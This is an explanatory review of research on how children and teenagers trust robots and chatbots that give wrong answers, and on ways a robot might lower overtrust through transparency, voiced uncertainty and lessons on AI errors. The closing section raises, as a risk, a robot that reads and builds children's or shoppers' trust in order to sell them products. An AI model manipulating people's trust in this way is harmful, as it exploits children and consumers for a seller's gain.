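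In a hypothetical conversation, a child asks a robot 20 questions and already knows the answers to five of them. The robot has a 2% chance of being wrong on each of those easy questions and a 25% chance on each of the other 15. On average it gives almost four wrong answers, but the child has only about a 10% chance of recognising even one. A child who notices no errors, and who tracks accuracy as preschoolers did in these experiments, will come to trust the robot more.

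Children can easily tell when a robot mishears them, because they know what they asked. For example, a child might ask about bears and hear the robot talk about pears. But children can notice such errors and still believe the robot's facts.

When children can't check what a speaker says, they use other clues, such as how informative the speaker is. Bernard and colleagues presented 225 children aged 4 to 11 with two speakers. One made true but empty statements, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", while the other said that a dibleur is a bird. Children as young as four preferred to ask and believe the more informative speaker, even without evidence that this speaker was right. They switched only when the informative speaker's claims were clearly false. A robot that runs on a language model nearly always gives a specific answer, so if children judged it the same way, its wrong answers would gain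 their trust as well as its right ones.

Real robots are right much of the time, whereas the robots in most of these experiments were either always right or always wrong. In a 2007 experiment, Pasquini and colleagues varied how often human informants were right. Four-year-olds could pick the better of two informants who were right 75% and 25% of the time, but three-year-olds preferred the better one only if that informant never made a mistake. A three-year-old may therefore fail to tell a fairly good robot from a poor one even after seeing all their errors.

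Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that future research could explore robots that make occasional errors on purpose in settings where too much trust would be unsafe. Their results give some reason to think that such errors would lower trust, but they would lower it for the robot's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

Telling the child about real mistakes would be more precise. In *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, Ronfard and Lane (2019) had a human informant make a series of false claims and revealed after each guess that the claim was wrong. Children quickly stopped believing the informant. They hadn't known the answers beforehand, so the errors lowered their trust only because they were corrected.

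Flanagan and colleagues did the same with a robot, and their results suggest that a preschooler who learns of one wrong answer will probably still believe the next. In their online game, a child chose among three invented names for an object after hearing which one the partner, a robot or a woman, thought was right. The screen then showed the correct answer. On the first round, before the child knew anything about the partner, 62% followed the robot and 61% the woman, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The partner was right four times and then began to make mistakes. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of children still followed its next suggestion, depending on the partner and how it reacted to the error. After the second mistake, the share fell sharply, to no more than 43% in any group.

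## Schoolchildren and teenagers who hear wrong answers from a robot

Preschoolers tend to stop believing a robot after hearing it call a car a book. Older children ask harder questions and are more likely to use a search robot for homework, so the case for lowering trust depends largely on whether they believe too much of what it tells them. Published results are mixed. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) titled their paper *Children conform, adults resist*, but Flanagan and colleagues (2024) concluded that school-age children are more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults are.

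### Three robots and an eye test

Vollmer and colleagues repeated an experiment from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a target line. The answer was easy to see, but the other people at the table were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. The real participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds.

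At a primary school in the Plymouth area of the UK, 43 children aged 7 to 9 took the same test, which the experimenter called an eye test. Twenty-one took it alone. The other 22 sat at a table with three Nao robots, which answered aloud before the child did and sometimes turned to look at the child afterwards.

Judging by the published statistics, children sitting with the robots picked the right line about 75% of the time in the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, compared with about 87% for children working alone. The 22 children with robots gave 264 answers in those rounds. Sixty-five were wrong, and 48 of those matched the robots' answer. Children working alone also made mistakes, so the robots probably account for about 30 of the wrong answers, or between one and two per child. In the rounds where the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than those on their own,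 so distraction doesn't explain the difference.

In the rounds where the robots answered incorrectly, 48 of the children's answers, or 18%, matched the robots'. Those 48 were 74% of the children's wrong answers in these rounds. Digital Trends mistakenly reported that 74% of the children gave the same incorrect answer as the robots.

Adults took the test too, in three groups of 20. Three robots had no measurable effect on them, but three people did, and about 12% of the answers adults gave with human companions matched the group's wrong line. The experiment had no group of children with human companions, because it is hard to find children who can play the part convincingly, so it can't show whether robots put more or less pressure on a child than classmates do. The result for children is also less certain than it looks, because the reported margin of error is about what one would get by treating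 every answer as independent, although each child gave many. A few very compliant children could have produced much of the effect.

The children probably didn't believe the robots. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people use others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they publicly agree with a group to be accepted by it. Vollmer and colleagues chose a task with obvious answers to study normative conformity. In Asch's experiments, participants who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. The Plymouth children answered aloud in front of the robots and an adult who had introduced the robots by name, and Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult's authority. In the terms of automation research, the children sometimes relied on the robots' answer, but nobody measured whether they trusted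 it.

### A robot that argues about electric circuits

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) tested older students with a robot that gave reasons for its answers. Forty Swedish high-school students (average age 17.7) each discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Teachers had given their classes a test on the same subject a month earlier, and the researchers used it to choose the statements and estimate how well each student should do.

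For each statement, the student first chose true or false on a screen. The robot then gave its answer and four arguments for it, and the student entered a final answer. Nobody told the student which answer was right. The robot was right about six statements and wrong about two. The researchers had picked those two from the easier material so that students would have a good chance of noticing the errors.

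The students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases (84%). They switched in 83 of 94 disagreements (88%) when the robot was right and in 34 of 45 (76%) when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The next table, calculated from the reported counts, shows the students' right answers before and after they heard the robot.

| Statements | Right before | Right after |
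|---|---|---|
| Six on which the robot was right (240 answers) | 146 (61%) | 229 (95%) |
| Two on which the robot was wrong (80 answers) | 45 (56%) | 11 (14%) |
| All eight (320 answers) | 191 (60%) | 240 (75%) |

González-Oliveras and colleagues stress that 30 of the 40 students ended up agreeing with the robot on both of its wrong answers. That count includes students who were already wrong before the robot spoke. Of the 69 wrong final answers to those two questions, students had given 35 before hearing the robot, and the robot's arguments produced the other 34. The robot's effect was still large, since three quarters of the students who started with the right answer gave it up.

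But the students also gained from listening. Their overall accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, which is exactly the robot's own accuracy. To see whether switching was reasonable, let *s* be the chance that the student is right and *r* the chance that the robot is. If their errors are independent and they disagree about a true-or-false statement, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)]

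With *s* at 60% and *r* at 75%, the formula gives 67%. In the experiment, the robot was right in 94 of the 139 disagreements, or 68%. The formula gives more than 50% whenever *r* is greater than *s*, so a student who wants the right answer should switch to the robot's answer unless they are more sure of their own.

Few students had good reason to be that sure, since they answered the two supposedly easy questions correctly only 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Afterwards, they rated how often the robot had been right at an average of 3.9 on a five-point scale, or about 78% if read as a percentage. By Lee and See's definition, which compares confidence with accuracy, these students did not overtrust the robot on average. Like Anna with her ten homework answers, they knew roughly how often the robot was right but had little idea which of its answers were right.

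### How sure the students were

González-Oliveras and colleagues asked the students only afterwards how certain they had been. On a five-point scale, students' certainty averaged 2.97 for the occasions when the robot convinced them and 2.92 for those when they refused to switch. These ratings are recollections, and there were only 22 refusals, so the similar averages don't rule out an effect of certainty. Students switched more often on harder questions, where they presumably felt less sure, which indirectly suggests that certainty did have an effect. Their ability, as estimated from the earlier test, made no difference.

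Seven students kept their own answer the first time they disagreed with the robot. They switched to the robot's answer in 58% of later disagreements, compared with 94% for the 32 students who had switched the first time. The researchers suggest that resisting once may have made the seven more confident, but these students may also have been more independent from the start.

The researchers varied how certain the robot seemed by changing its wording, speed of speech, pauses and facial expressions. On four questions where the robot was always right, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 94% of the time when it seemed certain (17 of 18 disagreements), 83% when it seemed neutral (19 of 23) and 71% when it seemed unsure (10 of 14). The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for students' ability and the questions' difficulty, gives a probability of 0.001 that chance alone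 would produce so large a difference between the certain and unsure robots. A simple comparison of the raw counts gives about 0.14, so the effect needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

Experience with language models seemed to make students more compliant. Those who used them more than average accepted the robot's wrong answers 71% more often than the others. A student who has had many good answers from ChatGPT might expect the same from a robot, although this one ran on a script. However, the researchers compared students on more than 20 questionnaire items, so one or two such differences would probably appear by chance.

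### Six-year-olds who give up sooner than adults

The partner in Flanagan's word-guessing game was either a robot or a woman, and was right four times and then wrong four times. The players were 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults with an average age of 34.

The adults trusted their partner more than the children did from the start. In the first round, about 80% of the adults took the robot's suggestion, compared with 62% of the children. In the last round, after the partner had made three mistakes in a row, 32% to 46% of the adults still followed it, depending on the group, compared with 11% to 25% of the children.

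To compare age groups, Flanagan and colleagues subtracted each person's rate of agreement in the first five rounds from the rate in the last three. The rate fell by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among preschoolers was in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. The researchers planned this comparison only after collecting the data, and the difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

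The children were no harder on the robot overall than on the woman, and the 6- and 7-year-olds were more forgiving of a robot that apologised for its mistakes than of a woman who did the same. Older children were less willing to follow a partner, even while the partner was always right. Flanagan and colleagues suspect that preschoolers treated the game as play, while children who had started school saw it as a test of how well they were learning.

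Greater scepticism isn't necessarily better judgement. After two mistakes, the partner had been right in four of six rounds. Anyone who expected its mistakes to be random would still have done best to follow it, since a guess among three names is right only a third of the time. The children who stopped following it did better because the researchers had arranged for every later suggestion to be wrong. Flanagan and colleagues similarly suggest that the adults were patient because people learn from experience that others are seldom always right or always wrong.

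The comparison is also weak evidence about the children most likely to search for information. The oldest children were 7, and nearly all the children had a parent with a college degree. An experimenter guided the children over a video call, whereas the adults came from a paid research website, played unsupervised, and may have cared less about the score.

### An error with no measurable effect

*Exploring space for robot mistakes in child robot interactions* (2022), by Stower and colleagues, reports a study of 72 slightly older children, aged 7 to 10. They worked on a task in computational thinking, which means planning steps that a computer could carry out. The task involved Cozmo, a small toy robot, and the researchers varied whether another robot, Nao, made an error during it. Nao's error had no statistically significant effect on how much the children liked it, how much they trusted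 it socially or as a competent partner, whether they told it about themselves, whether they followed its recommendations, or how well they did the task. Age was not related to the children's attitudes or behaviour towards Nao.

With only 72 children, the experiment makes a collapse in trust unlikely but can't rule out a moderate loss, so it doesn't prove that errors don't matter, although results like this are often read that way. If half the children saw the error, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only about one chance in seven of detecting a difference of a fifth. Even if the two groups had the same average, the true difference could be almost half a standard deviation in either direction. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a child followed one recommendation, the margin would be up to 23 percentage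 points.

Stower and colleagues also discuss limits in how they staged the error. Children who didn't notice it, or didn't think it mattered, had no reason to change their minds. Children who did notice and still followed Nao may have been overtrusting it, or they may have judged sensibly that one slip is a poor reason to reject a helpful robot. Which it was depends on how reliable Nao was in the rest of the task. A lack of effect therefore can't count as evidence against overtrust, because children who overtrust a robot would also keep trusting it after errors.

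In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Learning from (Robot) Failures*, Stower brought together several studies and found that errors generally did not harm children's views of robots, at least in short interactions. The results of Flanagan's game partly fit this finding, since most children forgave a first mistake but not a second.

### Guessing where a doll is hidden

Papers about overtrust sometimes cite the experiment by Di Dio and colleagues as evidence that children trust robots too much. In the experiment, 94 children in Milan, aged 3, 5, 7 and 9, each played a guessing game with a person on one day and a Nao robot on another. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes. The person or robot guessed first, then the child.

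The game had three phases of up to ten rounds each. In the first, the partner always guessed right until the child had copied its guess three times in a row. In the second, it always guessed wrong until the child had rejected its guess three times in a row. In the third, it guessed right again. Di Dio and colleagues scored how quickly the child began to follow the partner, stopped, and started again.

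The researchers gave the partner no more information than the child had about where the doll was, because they were studying how trust builds up without facts to base it on. Copying the robot therefore meant betting on its luck, which is different from believing what it says about Australia. A streak of lucky guesses might persuade a child that the partner knows where the doll is, but the game can't distinguish that belief from playful imitation.

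The scoring adds to the difficulty. A child who picked boxes at random would have a 51% chance of matching the partner three times in a row within ten rounds, which counts as acquiring trust. In the second phase, a partner that is always wrong about two boxes is as useful as one that is always right, because the child can choose the other box. Children who spot such patterns quickly would get lower trust scores. This could partly explain why children who were better at understanding false beliefs scored lower with both partners.

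Overall, the children followed the robot about as readily as the person. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, and children of all ages were slower to follow a partner again after it had let them down. A difference between partners appeared only when Di Dio and colleagues adjusted for the children's understanding of false beliefs, with 3-year-olds favouring the person and 7-year-olds the robot. The 3-year-olds' preference was 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 8, with a standard error of 0.67, which would not normally count as significant. The statistical evidence for the 7-year-olds' preference was stronger, but nearly all of them had passed the false-belief test, so the adjustment relied mainly on differences among younger children. Neither result shows that children trust a robot more than it deserves.

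### Chatbots, voice assistants and the robot's body

Most schoolchildren encounter talking machines as apps or speakers, and researchers have asked what children believe about these devices more often than they have tested those beliefs. In the 2026 Italian study behind the K-AI scale, for example, researchers asked children whether what a voice assistant says is always true, but did not record who believed ChatGPT's wrong answers. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite work by Krupp and colleagues (2024) in which older students working on physics problems often accepted ChatGPT's output without examining it.

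Flanagan and colleagues note that people can think search engines, voice assistants and language models are more reliable than humans because they have easy access to so much information. This may give children a reason to favour such machines. Children's trust in technology also varies with the subject, they add, for example between moral questions and personal ones. A child could accept a smart speaker's answer about Australia but reject its opinion of the child's best friend.

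Some newer research concerns errors that children can recognise by themselves. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* summarises a 2025 experiment in which children taught a robot to sort things into categories. Their responses varied with the robot's accuracy, which suggests that they kept track of what it knew. A teacher knows the right answers and expects mistakes, which gave these children two advantages over a child who asks a robot for help.

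A child may notice an error without showing it. *Calling for Backup* (2026), a study of children who experienced repeated communication failures with a robot, distinguishes performance errors, such as failing to register a command, from social errors, which break the rules of polite conversation. After one social error, a boy thought for a moment, then answered the robot's next question with no outward sign that anything was wrong. A program estimating trust from his speech would have had only that short pause as evidence.

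A robot's body might make its wrong answers more persuasive. Snap, Crackle and Pop sat at the table and could look at a child who was about to disagree. The Furhat could raise its eyebrows and nod while it argued. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared robots in the room with on-screen versions, Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) and Kennedy and colleagues (2015), the second of which was with children. Both found more compliance and conformity when the robot was in the room. But the Swedish students did not hear the same arguments from a person or a loudspeaker, or read them in print, so four plausible paragraphs about resistance and voltage might have persuaded them just as well on paper.

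Researchers could measure how much a robot's body adds to children's trust by giving them the same wrong answers in the same voice from a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. The difference would probably be largest when a child has to contradict the machine aloud. The body may matter very little when the child only has to write down a plain fact, such as the capital of Australia.

### Why the results differ

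Much of the conflict disappears once one asks what the child could check and whether anyone corrected the robot.

| Experiment | Could participants check the answer themselves? | Did they learn that it was wrong? | What counted as trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Yes, by looking | Nobody told them | Saying the robots' answer aloud |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues | Partly, from lessons | Nobody told them | Changing an answer after a discussion |
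| Flanagan and colleagues | No | Yes, after every round | Choosing the partner's word |
| Di Dio and colleagues | No | Yes, after every round | Copying three guesses in a row |

In Flanagan's game, children quickly learned that their partner had become unreliable because the screen showed them. The Swedish students never found out which answers were wrong, and González-Oliveras and colleagues found no sign that the robot's behaviour on earlier questions affected how often the students followed it later. Children who use a search robot at home, like the Swedish students, aren't told which of its answers are wrong.

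Knowledge does not reliably protect children from a robot's wrong answers. The Plymouth children could see which line was right but sometimes named another, and many of the Swedish students had studied circuits but still let the robot talk them out of a correct answer. These failures have different causes and would need different remedies. A hint that the robot might be wrong could help a student who is unsure about resistance, but it would do little for an 8-year-old who already knows the robots are wrong and doesn't want to stand out.

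That kind of social pressure should be weaker with one robot than with three. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity, and a doubtful parent or sibling nearby can be that dissenter for a child at home. But one robot can still exert some pressure. The Furhat reminded students of its answer and asked whether they agreed, and some may have said yes to end the discussion.

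The Swedish students' attitudes also didn't match their actions. They switched answers in 84% of disagreements, yet rated how much the robot had changed their minds at only 3.4 out of 5. González-Oliveras and colleagues can't say whether the students had doubts while switching or began to doubt only when the questionnaire implied that the robot had made mistakes.

Age is the hardest factor to isolate because every team gave its participants a different task. Flanagan's oldest players were 7, Vollmer's were 9, and the Swedish students were nearly adults. The Twente group designed its search robot for children aged 10 to 12. In the group's 2021 quiz, children of that age trusted both robots highly, but nobody compared their trust with the robots' accuracy. The Swedish experiment comes closest to their situation, with one robot, a subject the students partly knew and no corrections. A 10-year-old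 usually knows less about a subject than a 17-year-old who has just studied it, so the younger child can gain more from a robot's correct answers but is less likely to notice its mistakes.

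## What a robot can say or do to lower a child's trust

A 10-year-old who can't recognise a robot's mistakes needs a hint from an adult or the robot itself. Beelen and colleagues left open what a robot should do when it detects overtrust. Experiments with children have tested several possibilities, from telling them that the robot is only a machine to changing how it talks. Most of these experiments measured whether children's trust fell, but for a child doing homework, it matters more which answers the child stops believing.

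### Seven rejected answers

Suppose a robot answers 20 questions and gets 16 right. A child who hears no warnings accepts all 20 answers. If the robot adds "I'm not sure about this one" to seven of them, the child rejects those seven, of which three were wrong and four were right.

Another child hears beforehand that robots are often wrong, becomes generally suspicious, and rejects seven answers at random. In the table, resolution is the share of right answers the child accepts minus the share of wrong answers the child accepts.

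| What the child hears | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 16 | 0 points |
| A general caution | 2.6 on average | 10.4 on average | 0 points on average |
| Seven warnings | 1 | 12 | 50 points |

The child who heard the seven warnings is much better than the other cautious child at telling right answers from wrong ones. But both accept 13 of the 20 answers (65%), so a count of accepted answers would show the same drop in trust for both. Because the robot is right 80% of the time, the count would also suggest that both children undertrust it.

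Whether the warnings help depends on what the child does next. Four of the seven answers with warnings are right, so if the child leaves all seven blank, the number of right answers on the page falls from 16 to 12. That is an improvement only if writing down a wrong answer is more than a third worse than missing a right one. In a quiz with no penalty for errors, a child who can't check the seven answers should still write them down. If the child looks up all seven in a reliable atlas, the page has 19 right answers, so the robot should encourage the child to check an answer rather than just reject it.

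One child's result would be weak evidence, because a child who rejects seven answers at random has about a 10% chance of catching at least three of the four errors. Researchers could test the warnings by having the robot warn one group of children about its doubtful answers and another group about the same number of randomly chosen answers. Any difference in resolution between the groups would then come from which answers the robot warned about, not from how many.

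### Telling the child that the robot is a machine

In their 2020 experiment on transparency, van Straten and colleagues had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spend about 12 minutes with a Nao robot. The robot mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sitting beside them interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard facts unrelated to the robot, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards. The others heard about human capacities that the robot lacks. After the story, for example, the experimenter explained that the story had already been in Nao's computer, because robots can only say what is in their computer. The two scripts were almost equally long.

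The table shows the children's average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Unrelated facts | Facts about what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It has human-like abilities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Being with it feels like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| It is similar to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences except that in closeness were statistically significant. Trust fell by 0.44 points, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. It also varied more among the children who heard about the robot's limits (a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.53), so the explanations may have affected some children strongly and others hardly at all. A small loss of closeness is also possible, since the uncertainty range runs from a drop of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.10.

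Van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter give the explanations because children find an adult more credible than a robot, and because a robot that describes its own lack of self-awareness seems to contradict itself. In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. This lowered both their trust in the robot and their closeness to it. A robot could therefore deliver this message when it is alone with a child.

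Revealing how the robot works doesn't always lower trust. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot, and some of them could see a person operating it. These children considered the robot less autonomous and less human-like, but they trusted it as much as the other children did and felt just as close to it. If half the children saw the operator, the experiment had about a 96% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found in 2020. The robot's description of itself made no difference to trust either. *The next best friend?* (2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, concludes that transparency changes children's relationships with robots to some extent but doesn't prevent them.

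In 2020, van Straten and colleagues measured trust with their scale about secrets and honesty, so the children may still have believed the facts the robot told them. A child might reason that a machine without feelings has no motive to lie. In Flanagan's word-guessing game, children's trust in a robot's information was also unrelated to whether they believed it could think.

The explanation also needs updating for toys that run on a language model, because they compose new sentences instead of playing back stored ones. Scientific American advises parents to tell children that AI is often wrong because it guesses which words should come next. This gives a child a reason to doubt the robot's facts but doesn't help the child work out which ones to doubt.

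### Changing how the robot talks

A robot could also avoid behaviour that raises trust. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) tested two conversational habits with 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child read eight questions from a sheet, such as how old the robot was, and a Nao robot answered without moving. With some children, the robot asked a question back after four of its answers, such as "And you? How old are you?"

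Children whom the robot asked questions trusted it more, averaging 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.85 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups felt equally close to the robot. The children who were asked questions believed more strongly that the robot understood their thoughts, and in an exploratory analysis this belief appeared to account for much of the extra trust. The belief was mistaken, because a hidden experimenter was choosing the robot's replies from a prepared set. The questions also made the conversation longer, which may have increased trust too.

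A robot could leave out such small talk, but a search robot has to ask some questions to find out what the child means. If these questions also raise trust, the robot becomes more persuasive as it gets better at searching. Some of the extra trust would be justified, because a robot that understands what the child is asking is more likely to answer correctly.

The other habit was admitting weakness. The robot told some children, for example, that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and told others neutral facts about itself. Average trust was 3.98 among children who heard about weaknesses and 3.97 among those who heard neutral facts. The weaknesses concerned the robot's machinery, so they gave children no reason to doubt its knowledge. A robot that admitted to being poor at history might have a different effect.

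Jokes may lower trust slightly. Smakman, Preciado Vanegas and colleagues (2022), in *A trustworthy robot buddy for primary school children*, varied a robot's intonation, voice and humour at a school. Most children tended to trust the robot at their first meeting whatever it did, but humour seemed to reduce their trust, especially among girls and children who had never interacted with a robot. The children who designed homework robots for the Twente group often wanted a funny one, so a joking robot could be popular and still be trusted a little less. But jokes are unrelated to accuracy, so they would reduce trust in the robot's correct answers as much as in its wrong ones.

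In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* (Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues, 2021), 69 children aged 7 to 9 played a game with a robot that was either pursuing a reward or trying to avoid a danger. In earlier research, adults who focused on avoiding losses were less trusting. The children liked the robot more when it was avoiding danger, but the experiment found no direct effect on their trust. With so few children, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

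Children who found this robot likeable and competent trusted it more but were less inclined to accept its suggestions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a robot that made itself less likeable could score lower on trust while children followed its advice more often. But this is only a correlation, and accepting a suggestion in a game differs from believing a fact.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A robot can express doubt about a single answer, whereas its personality affects all of them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes LUMI, a tool that lets students build a chatbot and choose how confident it sounds. At the low setting the chatbot says it isn't sure, at the medium setting it suggests verifying the answer, and at the high setting it states the answer flatly. A robot could choose one of these settings for each answer,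 depending on how likely it was to be right.

A robot that seems unsure can do harm when its answer is right. In the Swedish experiment on electric circuits, students switched to the robot's answer less often when it seemed unsure. But the robot was right on all the questions used for this comparison, so students who didn't switch kept a wrong answer.

Ozturk and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which learners adopted fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty about every answer. The effects on learning were mixed. Uncertainty about every answer doesn't help a learner identify the wrong ones, so it works like the general caution in the example. Younger children may respond differently from these learners or the Swedish students.

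Many younger children seem to prefer a machine that sounds confident. In three workshops, 115 students built chatbots with versions of LUMI. Ozturk and colleagues compared the settings the students chose on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Students | Confidence | Openness about limits |
|---|---|---|
| 76 aged 7 to 9 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 24 aged 10 to 13 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 15 aged 14 to 18 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

None of the youngest children's chatbots had the low confidence setting. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger students may take a confident tone as a sign of trustworthiness. If so, they would easily lose trust in a hesitant robot, but they might also abandon it for one that never hesitates. Each age group attended a different programme, so age may not be the only reason for the differences between the groups.

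Some students understood that a confident tone doesn't show that an answer is right. One middle-school student turned the confidence "way up" on a chatbot they had built to give wrong answers, but chose medium confidence for a homework chatbot so that it would accept corrections. LUMI shows the model's confidence in each answer separately from its tone, on a bar from 0 to 100. A robot could say such a number aloud, for example "I'm 60% sure", but this would be useful only if about 60% of the answers it gave with that number were right.

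A robot can also say where an answer comes from. Ozturk and colleagues report that *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022), by Van Brummelen and colleagues, found that children's trust changed most when they learned about an agent's sources of information. This can improve calibration if children come to trust an answer from an encyclopedia more and one from an unknown website less. But a language model that hasn't searched for anything has no particular source to name, and may invent one.

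Inviting the child to check avoids some of these problems, because the child doesn't have to rely on what the robot says about its own reliability. LUMI has one button that sends a reply to another model for fact-checking and another that shows two models' answers side by side. This is quicker than opening an atlas but less reliable, since two models can make the same mistake. A child talking to a robot would also have to interrupt the conversation to check, and many may not bother.

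### Teaching children how AI goes wrong

Adults can prepare children before a robot gives them a wrong answer. In the LUMI workshops, students aged 10 and over rated their own awareness of chatbots' false answers before and after the course, on items such as whether they could identify a made-up answer and whether they regularly checked what AI told them. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.54 points among middle-school students and 0.61 among high-school students.

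These ratings show that the students felt better prepared, but not that they caught more errors. There was no untaught comparison group, and the students knew what the course was meant to teach them. Their confidence that they could build a trustworthy chatbot rose even more, by about one point. Students who become very confident might check less, particularly when using their own chatbot.

The students also practised on planted errors. A separate model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot. If they were vague or inconsistent, the program rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but false, with no sign of the change on the screen. It stopped rewriting replies once the instructions were good enough. This gave students realistic mistakes to find, but it could also teach them that a chatbot tells the truth when given good instructions. Better instructions can reduce a language model's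 errors but don't eliminate them.

Ozturk and colleagues also found that some students meant something unexpected by trust. Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student considered both of their chatbots fairly trustworthy, including one designed to be wrong, because they did what they were meant to do. If asked on a questionnaire only whether that chatbot was trustworthy, this student would appear to overtrust it, despite knowing that its answers were false.

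*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a version for younger children in which they turn a toy into a talking character. Teachers can insert factual errors into the toy's replies, and in one lesson the children check its claims against a text. The text gives them independent knowledge, which a child asking a robot for help usually lacks. Ozturk and colleagues used ToyTalk with the 7- to 9-year-olds in a three-week summer programme. To avoid burdening the children, they collected teachers' observations instead of surveys or interviews, so they did not measure whether the children's trust changed.

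Other lessons have made children more sceptical in general. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* mentions an earlier course on social robots in which children who took a unit on the technology's effects on society generally came to trust the robot less. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study by Druga and Ko in which children trained their own machine-learning models and became more sceptical of what devices can do, and more inclined to credit programmers for it. Such a drop in trust could lead a child to believe fewer of a robot's right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones.

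Children may learn more from errors they can see for themselves. Neuroscience News' *Kids Outsmart AI in Puzzle Game That Builds Critical Thinking* describes a game in which children solve visual puzzles and compare their solutions with a chatbot's. Even when the chatbot gets the right answer, its explanation is often wrong. The game depends on puzzles that are easy for children and hard for AI, so teachers will need new ones as the models improve. It also can't teach a child to recognise when a chatbot names the wrong capital city, because the wrong answer sounds as plausible as the right one.

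However, noticing some errors may make children more careful about claims they can't judge. Scientific American reports that children who had noticed misinformation on a platform looked for more evidence before accepting a new claim, while those who had seen none hardly checked. This is more useful than a drop in trust, because a child who checks can still accept the right answers. A robot could encourage checking by pointing out its mistakes when it discovers them, without making any on purpose. The article also advises parents to question a suspicious AI summary aloud and show how they compare it with other sources.

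### Whether children keep listening to warnings

The drop in trust in the 2020 transparency experiment may not have lasted. Van Straten and colleagues measured it immediately after a single meeting. Once every child had taken part, they explained the robot's limits to the whole class, including the children who had heard about dragons and wizards. This was fair to the children, but nobody could then compare the two groups a week later. The museum experiment also ended with a video explaining to every child how the robot worked.

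In the imaginary-cat experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, adults distrusted the robot after watching a video of it failing, but a week of good service erased most of that distrust. A child who learns on Monday that a robot is only a machine could forget the lesson just as quickly if the robot gives 20 plausible answers by Friday.

Repeated warnings could prevent this, but children may get used to them. In the example with 20 questions, four of the seven answers with warnings were right. A child who looks up all seven will find that most were right and may stop checking. That would be a mistake, since 43% of the answers with warnings were wrong, compared with 8% of those without. A child who never checks won't learn whether the warnings are useful and may come to treat "I'm not sure" as a habit of speech. To find out whether children get used to warnings, researchers would have to follow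 the same children for several weeks and record how often they check an answer after a warning.

The sense-think-act loop is meant to limit warnings by giving them only to children who trust the robot too much. The experiments with children didn't test this, because the researchers fixed the robot's behaviour for each group in advance. In the transparency experiment, for example, a child who already doubted the robot heard the same 14 explanations as one who believed everything. A test could compare children whose robot warns them only when their estimated trust is too high with children who hear the same number of warnings regardless of their trust.

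*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes a pilot at Laurentian University in Canada in which adults solved a mystery with a small mobile robot. One version offered help and encouragement when it inferred from the conversation that the person was hesitant or frustrated. The other mostly gave help when asked. People trusted the responsive robot more, although their accuracy on the tasks did not reliably differ. The study was small, and assignment to the two versions wasn't fully random because some participants dropped out.

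This robot was meant to help people, and it responded to their mood rather than their trust. Its effect could be a problem for a robot that listens for overtrust. Suppose the robot detects that a child has accepted "Sydney" very quickly and says, "You sound sure. Shall we check?" The child may look it up, but may also conclude that the robot understands what they are thinking. In the museum experiment, children who believed this about the robot trusted it more.

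## The risks of a robot that reads and steers a child's trust

A robot that can lower a child's trust can also raise it. Velner and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper that proposes the sense-think-act loop, where they imagine a company with dubious products that installs a robot to talk to shoppers. The robot builds the shoppers' trust and tells them they will definitely need a product, and they buy it without thinking much about the risks.

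Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers behind the Plymouth eye test, told Euronews (2018) that this kind of influence could lead people to buy things they probably don't need. Belpaeme added that it could also help people, such as a child who wants to lose weight.

### What a seller could do with a poor detector

A company can count purchases to find out whether its robot sells products, without analysing voices. A trust detector would still help in conversations where nothing is for sale yet, since the company could learn which behaviour gains children's trust and save the sales pitch for later.

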